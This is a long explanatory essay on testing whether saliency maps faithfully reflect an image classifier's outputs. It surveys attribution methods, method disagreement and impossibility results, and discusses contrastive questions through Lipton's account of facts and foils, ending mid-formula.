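# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful: pointwise and contrastive questions, single classes and groups of classes

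## What is a saliency map, and when is it faithful?

A saliency map is a grid of scores for how much each pixel or small patch of an image mattered to a chosen output of an image classifier. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the image. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and in medical imaging a map can show a clinician which part of a scan influenced a prediction. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, call saliency maps the dominant approach in computer vision to explaining a model's decision on a single image.

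A saliency map can look sensible and still have little to do with what the classifier's output depends on. A map is even harder to judge if the question it should answer is unspecified, because "why husky?" and "why husky rather than malamute?" concern different quantities inside the same classifier. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions into a taxonomy and proposes tests to go with it. To follow both, readers need some idea of how a classifier produces its output and how the common methods turn that output into a map.

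### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and computes one number for each label on a fixed list. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a classifier with 1,000 labels on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Many of these labels are narrow. For example, there are separate labels for huskies and malamutes, two similar-looking sled dogs, but none for "dog".

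A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns pixels into labels through many layers of computation. A layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and records where each filter responds. The record for one filter is a feature map, a grid that corresponds roughly to positions in the photograph. Filters in early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and those in late layers to larger parts of objects. The last step combines the late features into a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number.

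A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that for a class $c$ with logit $S_c$

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}.$$

Take an invented classifier with only three classes and a photograph of a husky:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 4 | 54.6 | 0.72 |
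| Malamute | 3 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| Cat | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Now suppose someone paints over part of the photograph, and the malamute logit drops from 3 to 1 while the other two logits stay the same. The husky probability rises from 0.72 to 0.94, although the husky logit has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they generated images to typify a class. A procedure that maximises a class's probability can succeed by lowering the logits of the other classes, so they maximised the class's logit instead. A map of the husky logit can likewise differ from a map of the husky probability, because the probability includes a comparison with every other class.

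### How the main methods score pixels

The simplest score is a gradient, the rate at which the class logit changes when one pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the gradients for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the three colour channels. They argued that the network behaves approximately like a linear function close to any given image, and that the gradients are that function's weights.

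Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give $x$ no credit, yet moving $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for missing information, normally a black image, and fades the photograph in along a straight line. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value:

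$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the baseline and $F$ the output to be explained. In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages to one half; multiplied by the distance of 2, that gives a score of 1. In general the scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. The formula has a side effect, too. Against a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to the dog's nose.

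Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in that layer by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used, but it depends clearly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a refinement of the pixel gradient, gave nearly the same picture for both classes.

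Masking methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Two later methods, LIME and RISE, use random masks. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. RISE lays random masks on a grid and averages their effect at each position. Both methods work on any classifier, but they are slow. Gomez and Mouchère count 15,000 runs of the classifier per image for LIME and 8,000 for RISE.

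*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a masking method that takes its masks from the network itself. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the region where the map is active remains visible. The class score for this masked photograph determines the feature map's weight. Wang and colleagues had noticed a case in which the feature map with the largest gradient-based weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score least. They also found that with raw logits as weights, the map for "tiger cat" marked both the cat and a dog beside it, but after a softmax step it marked only the cat.

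SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing out a joint cost or gain. If we switch the features (pixels or superpixels) one by one from their baseline values to their actual values, each switch changes the output by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders of the features. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, so every practical version of SHAP approximates this average. Elisha and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which approximates it using gradients.

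Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree about simple functions even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because that number determines the minimum. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output rises above 0 only when both numbers do. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Two maps can therefore differ without either containing an error.

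Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so they need other tools. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. With 16 by 16 pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph becomes 196 patches. The network adds one element to the sequence, the classification token, and uses it to compute the class scores at the end. In every layer, each element takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes separately for each image.

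The most direct map shows how much the classification token attends to each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers to approximate how information travels from the patches to the token. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that neither map is specific to a class, so the maps for "husky" and "cat" would be the same. Gradient rollout makes the map class-specific by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Transformer Attribution, also class-specific, passes relevance backwards from the class score through the layers.

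*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) extends Integrated Gradients to a network's internal layers. The method, IIA, works on both CNNs and transformers. It fades in the photograph as before, and at each step it also fades in the last layer's feature maps, or its attention weights in a transformer. With ten steps for each, this double version sums over 100 combinations. A triple version adds the second-to-last layer. Inside the sum, the CNN version multiplies each feature map by its gradient, and the transformer version uses gradient rollout. Integrated Gradients is the special case in which only the photograph varies. Three of the five people who developed IIA (Barkan, Elisha and Koenigstein) also wrote *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, which includes IIA among the methods it compares.

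### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person expects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for systems that process language, and it applies unchanged to images.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose, so it classified a husky on snow as a wolf. For that mistake, a map that marks the snow is faithful, even if snow seems a strange reason to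 predict a wolf. A map that marks the ears and muzzle would look more plausible but would misrepresent how this classifier made its prediction.

The team then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Choosing the map that looked most sensible would have meant rejecting the one that helped the students.

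Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether a map matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also rule out labels supplied by people, which encode what the model ought to do, and measures of how well people perform with the explanations. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with its help, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will always be faithful, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no answer.

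Researchers usually replace human judgement with a removal test. They hide the pixels that a map ranks highest, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. The more faithful the map, the further the score should fall compared with hiding the same number of pixels at random.

In medicine, a fault in the saliency map is easy to confuse with a fault in the classifier. If a classifier ignores a lesion, a faithful map of it should miss the lesion too. Poolpol and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights a lesion even though disturbing that region barely changes the prediction. They also describe a faithful map that is no help to a clinician in understanding disease, because the model relies on something irrelevant. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, therefore assesses the map and the classifier separately. To assess the map, it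 compares how much the score falls when the most salient pixels are removed first with how much it falls when the least salient are removed first. To assess the classifier, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the effect with that of filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

Making maps more plausible also doesn't necessarily improve the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines explanation-guided learning, which trains a model to have explanations that focus on regions people consider relevant. In a controlled experiment with a built-in shortcut comparable to the snow, models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and better-behaved models did not necessarily have more plausible maps.

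### Four questions about one husky

A saliency map is faithful or unfaithful to a particular output. Poolpol and colleagues showed how much this matters when they averaged Grad-CAM maps over the three classes of a breast MRI classifier (no lesion, benign, malignant). On a removal test where lower is better, the averaged maps scored 0.475, closer to a random ordering (0.512) than to the single-class maps (0.336). The averaged maps also counted negative contributions as positive, so mixing the classes may not explain the whole difference.

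Choosing a class still leaves room for several questions. Someone looking at a photograph that a classifier has labelled "husky" might ask:

- Why husky?
- Why husky rather than malamute?
- Why dog?
- Why dog rather than cat?

Four questions about the husky in the three-class example may each need a different map. The husky logit was 4 and the malamute logit 3. Suppose that hiding the ears and muzzle lowers both logits by 2, and that hiding the blue eyes lowers only the husky logit, by 1. For "why husky?" the ears and muzzle matter most. For "why husky rather than malamute?" they don't matter, because the husky still leads by 1 without them, while hiding the eyes ties the two breeds. The ears and muzzle matter again for "why dog?" because both breeds share them, but the classifier has no output for "dog", so someone must first decide how to build one from the breeds. For "why dog rather than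 cat?" the muzzle may matter more than the pointed ears, which cats also have. Elisha and colleagues make the same point about fur, whose texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

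## Why is there no agreement on what saliency maps are for?

People who ask "why husky?" may want the answer for different reasons. Researchers who run removal tests treat a saliency map as a description of what the model computes. Others want the map to locate the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to segment objects. Elisha and colleagues list several localisation tests, including the Pointing Game, which compares a map with the objects people have marked in the image. Developers want help with debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no side on the wider value of explanations and treats them as one signal among several for checking a model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. In one of their examples, LIME lists the symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu, and a doctor uses them to judge the diagnosis.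 Elisha and colleagues want a map to answer its user's particular question.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add two purposes that are more ambitious. Some scientists hope that explanations will reveal unknown associations, such as those between genes and a disease. Others use explanations to choose interventions, such as a medication for a patient in intensive care.

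### A watermark on a horse photograph

A single map can serve one of these purposes and fail another. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), about 20% of the horse training photographs in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled images, carried a watermark. A classifier could learn to predict "horse" from the watermark, and its map for one such photograph could then mark only the watermark.

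| Purpose | Does the map succeed? |
|---|---|
| Report on what the model computes | Yes, because the prediction depends on the watermark |
| Locate the object | No, because the horse is unmarked |
| Help with debugging | Yes, if a developer looks at this photograph |
| Answer a user's question | Yes for "why horse?", but perhaps not for "why horse rather than zebra?", if the watermark raises both scores equally |
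| Support warranted trust | Yes, if it leads the user to distrust the classifier |

The condition on debugging matters in practice because a developer who inspects ten horse photographs at random from such a collection has about an 11% chance of seeing no watermark. Even if a model uses a shortcut consistently, its explanations may not reveal it in every image, according to the same work.

A map can also fail in the opposite way, by finding the object but revealing little about the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could classify no better than chance, yet most methods produced maps of a zero that looked very similar to those from a properly trained network. Only two of the methods fully passed the team's checks. Part of the resemblance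 may come from the images, since everything around the digit is black. A method that multiplies by the pixel's value, with black as its baseline, will outline the zero whatever the network has learned.

### Arguments for naming the purpose first

Zachary Lipton complained in 2018 that researchers invoke interpretability without specifying what it is for. Elisha and colleagues, who build on his argument, describe the result as a multitude of methods with different and sometimes conflicting goals. A method that is good at locating the horse in the photograph and one that is good at showing what the model relied on will produce different maps, even if neither is defective, and we can't rank them until someone specifies the purpose.

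In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked researchers to state clearly what an explanation should achieve, and sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the actual task, such as radiologists reading scans with the help of maps. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. A functionally grounded evaluation, such as a removal test, uses a computed measure instead of people. A good result on such a test supports a claim about usefulness only if there is evidence that the measure correlates with success at the actual task.

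Saliency maps can help people with one task much more than with another. In an online study, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed one group of participants maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards from the output to the pixels. The maps helped participants learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in anticipating the network's output for new images.

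By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the Pointing Game measures plausibility, because it uses human labels. If a classifier relies on a watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark and fail the Pointing Game, because the watermark lies outside the object that people labelled.

### What happens when methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanations of the same prediction conflict and what people do about it. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists from three companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often run into disagreements. The researchers counted two methods as disagreeing if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in raw scores, because 24 of the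 25 data scientists thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

The team then measured disagreement on tables of data, text and images. For images, they used a classifier trained on ImageNet and computed rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear model to masked inputs, had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when both scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. But the two pairs also use different methods, and LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, which could also explain their agreement. Comparing the rankings of every pixel in a photograph is also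 a severe test of agreement.

Their results on tabular data are more informative about the cause. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features and labels each defendant as having a high or low risk of reoffending. On this dataset, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with "gradient times input", which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But plain gradients and Integrated Gradients disagreed, as we would expect if the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while the other two estimate how much the feature's current value contributes to the output. A feature with a steep gradient and a value near zero will score high on sensitivity and low on contribution, and both scores can be correct.

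In the last part of the study, 25 participants, 12 of them from the earlier interviews, compared five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The most common reason (33%) was that one method was inherently better, for example because of its theory or because it was more recent. The next most common (32%) was that one explanation matched intuition better, the criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg reject. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons concerns what the explanation was for, but the prompts gave participants no task and asked only which explanation they would rely on.

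Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants used ad hoc heuristics or were uncertain how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this means 12 of the 14 people who said they met such disagreements. It is reasonable evidence that practitioners have this problem, but weak evidence of how common it is.

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations make implicit assumptions and do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully. They also conclude that the maps provide too little information about the network's accuracy, the relationship between classes and modifications of the image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, that metrics for evaluating saliency maps can be statistically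 unreliable.

The point about classes applies to anyone who uses a map of the husky logit to explain how the classifier tells huskies from malamutes, but it applies less to a developer who only wants to know which pixels the logit depends on.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the best-known methods can be no better than guessing for one common purpose. That purpose is to infer how a model's output changes when a feature changes within some range of its present value. For instance, a hospital might want to know whether a classifier responds to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

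The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

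The difficulty arises even when a model has only one feature. Let the feature's baseline value be 0 and its present value be 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present value, and keeps rising beyond it. Model B's output also starts at 0, but climbs to 1.5 halfway along, then falls to 1 at the present value and keeps falling. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the present value minus the output at the baseline, so both models get a score of 1. The score therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature slightly would raise A's output but lower B's.

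The proof generalises this. For any behaviour near the image and any score, there is a model that combines the two, because the function can bend as needed outside the range of interest. Suppose a user must decide from the score whether the output is rising or falling. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a rising model the specificity, and that of recognising a falling model the sensitivity. The theorem states that

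$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, with one half for each, already reaches this limit.

The conditions are mild. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of interest, and the class of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. But the guarantee concerns the worst case over all such models, and training might produce better-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three image datasets and five tabular ones. They trained ten networks per dataset, took 20 test examples and compared the scores with how the network's output changed when they varied one feature at a time. For images, they varied a sample of ten pixels.

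On the images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments concern single pixels, which few users would ask about, so they are weaker evidence against maps that people read patch by patch.

Gradients still show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and all the tested methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. One can also query the model repeatedly instead of using a map. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity for ten watermark pixels, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. That is not many more queries than a single LIME map needs. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM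 and Score-CAM, because their scores do not in general add up to a difference in output, but this does not show that they work.

The score of 1 is still meaningful despite the theorem. It exactly answers a different question, namely how far the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline. With many features, the scores no longer answer this exactly for each feature, but removal tests concern this kind of large change. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the task concretely and then looking for a method that addresses it directly.

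*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes a different limit. When features are correlated with each other, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The basic four-line proof requires only the "Rashomon property", roughly that equally good models can rely on the features differently. Someone asking about one particular classifier may be able to give up stability across models, but a scientist looking for a lasting association probably cannot.

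### Where the disagreements come from

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between methods to two technical choices, masking (what replaces a feature when a method removes it) and interaction (how a method credits features that act together). It first sets aside cases where the methods explain different things, such as one prediction and the whole model, because those explanations were never comparable.

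Herbinger and colleagues give the example of a model with the output $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_1$ varies around zero and $X_2$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, the term $3X_1X_2$ contributes 3. A method that considers $X_1$ alone and averages over $X_2$ gives $X_1$ a score of 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. A method that removes $X_1$ from the complete input gives it 3, and the Shapley value splits the credit and gives it 1.5. If we look only at cases where $X_2$ is 1, the term becomes $3X_1$ and the methods agree. They developed an algorithm that searches for regions of the data where this happens.

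How $X_3$ is masked matters in the example because $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. If the replacement values for $X_3$ ignore $X_4$, then $X_4$ gets credit only for its own term. If the replacement values must be consistent with $X_4$, then $X_4$ also gets credit for what it reveals about $X_3$. In a photograph, the choice might be between painting a patch black and filling it in to match the surrounding fur.

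Features can interact in photographs as well. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by its blue eyes and one eye is enough. Hiding one eye in the full photograph doesn't change the score, but uncovering one eye when the whole photograph is hidden raises it by the full amount. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups of features, such as patches of pixels, cause disagreements both between methods and between faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, one explanation is best on all the metrics. Treating both eyes as one patch would remove the disagreement in the husky example.

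However, this would settle the disagreement by answering a different question. A user who wants to know about the left eye still has to decide whether the right eye should be visible. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* goes further and trains the model so that different methods agree, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence that a given method is correct.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, proposes documenting the differences instead of removing them. The framework records how a method interprets the data, the model and the output, any later analysis, and how it combines the results. It also records the question, the audience, and the assumptions and limits behind each claim. A record for a Grad-CAM map might list the question ("why husky?"), the evidence (the last layer's feature maps and the gradients of the husky logit), and the method's use of a single weight for each feature map.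 With records like this, the participants who had to choose between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients could have seen that the two measure different things. Zhong states that a record does not establish that an explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it.

### A missing question or a missing definition?

Elisha and colleagues believe that most researchers optimise saliency maps without considering what question the user wants answered. Haufe and colleagues argue instead that the methods lack a well-defined problem and a criterion for a correct answer. They point out that LIME's developers never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance.

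Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the target but helps the model remove noise from another feature. For example, the shade of the fur might distinguish huskies from malamutes, but the lighting in a photograph also affects how bright the fur looks. A good classifier could estimate the lighting from the background and subtract its effect. The background would then improve the prediction, although it has nothing to do with the breed.

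In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated how popular methods behave on a problem with two features and correlated noise, and found that most gave the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among these methods, along with pixel flipping, which is a removal test. Two-feature problems cannot show how often this affects real image classifiers.

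A map that marks the background may be right or wrong depending on its purpose. It describes the model correctly, because the model does use the background in its calculation. But it would mislead a developer who took the background for a shortcut like the watermark. It would also mislead someone who wanted to know what happens on a brighter day, because the light would change the fur and the background together and the output would stay the same.

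The RFxG question does not decide between these readings. "Why husky rather than malamute?" specifies the alternative and the level of detail, but it leaves open whether the background belongs in the answer. Haufe and colleagues have the stronger case here, and it also applies to the four RFxG metrics, which are themselves removal tests. A formal definition is not enough either, because a perfect criterion for the husky logit would still be the wrong one for a user comparing two breeds. Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness must depend on the use. The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, provided that "the user's question" specifies the classes, the change to the image the user has in mind, and whether the answer should describe only the model or also the world in which the photograph was taken.

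## Which questions can a saliency map be asked?

The Reference-Frame × Granularity (RFxG) taxonomy covers one part of a user's question, the choice of classes. Elisha and colleagues sort these choices along two axes. The reference frame is what the explanation is relative to. A question is pointwise if it names no alternative ("why husky?") and contrastive if it does ("why husky rather than malamute?"). Granularity is how broad the categories are. A question can be about a single label (class-level) or a set of labels, such as all the dogs (group-level).

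Their main example is a photograph of a sports car. The group "car" contains ten ImageNet classes: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance. Someone could ask five questions about the photograph:

| Question | Named alternative | Granularity |
|---|---|---|
| Why sports car? | None | Class |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | One class | Class against class |
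| Why sports car and not other cars? | The rest of the group | Class against group |
| Why car? | None | Group |
| Why car and not truck? | Another group | Group against group |

Suppose the car is low and has a fixed roof. Its wheels are evidence for "sports car", but convertibles have wheels too, so the roof matters more for "why sports car and not convertible?". Ambulances and minivans also have fixed roofs, so a map for "why sports car and not other cars?" might mark the low body instead. The wheels matter again for "why car?", but not for "why car and not truck?", because trucks also have wheels.

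Elisha and colleagues place the comparison with other cars between the corners of their diagram, because it compares a single class with a group. A contrastive question has a level of granularity for each side. If we specify the two levels separately, there are six kinds of question. The one missing from the table compares a group with a single class, as in "why car and not tractor?".

### Facts and foils

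The theory behind the reference-frame axis comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), he argues that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and most don't interest the person asking. His later paper *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. The famine is the fact, and whatever we contrast it with is the foil.

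Lipton proposes that a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not also invite him. Similarly, the wheels cannot explain why "sports car" beat "convertible" if they raise both scores equally.

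Lipton rejects a simpler approach, which is to explain the fact on its own and then point out that it ruled out the foil, because every explanation of the fact would then be equally good for every incompatible foil. Using an ordinary "sports car" map to explain why the classifier did not choose "convertible" is roughly the same mistake.

Contrastive questions also have practical advantages. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, so removing one of them might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to help with the repair. Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) discusses Lipton's example of a trip to the theater. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers*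 rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all.

Naming a foil also makes a question more definite. A photograph could fail to show a sports car in countless ways, so it is easier to say how it would differ if it showed a convertible than if it merely didn't show a sports car. Lipton notes that we would ideally compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not happen, but in practice we have to find a similar case. With a classifier we can come much closer to the ideal, because we can edit the photograph and run the classifier again.

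Lipton does not settle what to say when several differences work against each other. This is common in photographs, where a low body might favour "sports car" while a patch of open sky above the seats favours "convertible". His theory explains why the foil matters but does not give a formula for scoring pixels.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) applies research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to AI. It reviews more than 250 papers, according to *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023). Miller reports that people explain an event relative to a foil, something that did not happen, and that most researchers in the area think every "why" question has one, even if nobody states it. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window"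 or "rather than Michael opening it". People are good at inferring which foil the speaker means. This is good evidence that contrastive questions come naturally to people, but weaker evidence about which foils they have in mind when they look at a classifier's output.

### Who chooses the foil?

People sometimes infer the wrong foil. In Gijsbers's retelling of a well-known story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a moral life. Software that computes saliency maps has even less context than Sutton had, because it receives only a photograph and a class. If the user names no foil, a developer's rule has to supply one.

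Xie and colleagues found five ways of choosing the foil in earlier work:

- all the other classes together;
- any other class;
- the class with the second-highest probability;
- a class that the user picks;
- the class that another, smaller model predicts.

The foil is certain to be the one the user meant only if the user picks it. The runner-up is a natural default, but it may refer to a different object. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a classifier assigned a photograph of several musical instruments probabilities of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. The runner-up to "cello" is "acoustic guitar", but the evidence for that label is on the other side of the picture. "Violin" comes fourth, but it competes with "cello" as a label for the same instrument. Xie and colleagues compare "cello" with "violin" because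 the classifier tends to rank these two labels highly together.

Elisha and colleagues use the highest-scoring rival from the same group, with groups taken from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. This prevents comparisons with unrelated objects, but it can also exclude the classifier's strongest alternative. In another photograph from Xie and colleagues, a classifier gave "screwdriver" a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38. The two look alike but are far apart in WordNet, so the WordNet rule would probably compare the screwdriver with another tool. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, which needs a consistent rule, but it would not help a user who wants to know why the classifier nearly called a screwdriver a syringe.

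### Are the two axes independent?

Elisha and colleagues call the axes "orthogonal", and a user can ask either a pointwise or a contrastive question about a class or a group. But "why dog?" could also mean "why dog rather than anything else?", which would make it a contrastive question with a very broad foil.

Philosophers disagree about whether any explanation is free of contrast. Contrastivists think that questions without a stated foil are ambiguous. Opponents such as David-Hillel Ruben think that "rather than not" adds nothing, and Ruben calls it "a tedious pleonasm". Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation, which would cover every way the event could have failed to happen. Since nobody can give a full explanation, he considers the remaining dispute merely verbal.

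For a classifier, this is more than a difference in wording, because the husky probability includes a comparison with the other classes and the husky logit does not. With the earlier logits of 4 for husky, 3 for malamute and 0 for cat, the odds of husky against everything else are 54.6 to 21.1, and malamute contributes 20.1 of the 21.1. A small change in the malamute logit therefore affects the husky probability about 20 times as much as the same change in the cat logit. So a gradient map of the husky probability comes close to answering "why husky rather than malamute?", even if the user asked only "why husky?".

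Now suppose the user asks "why dog?" and we explain the combined probability of the two breeds, which is 0.99. The malamute is now part of the fact and the cat is the only alternative left, so changing the granularity of the question has also changed the foil.

We can see the connection between the two kinds of question more exactly by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, whom Gijsbers discusses. Hitchcock holds that to explain "p rather than q" is to explain p, given that either p or q is true. For the two breeds, the corresponding probability is

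$$P(\text{husky} \mid \text{husky or malamute}) = \frac{e^{S_h}}{e^{S_h}+e^{S_m}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_h-S_m)}},$$

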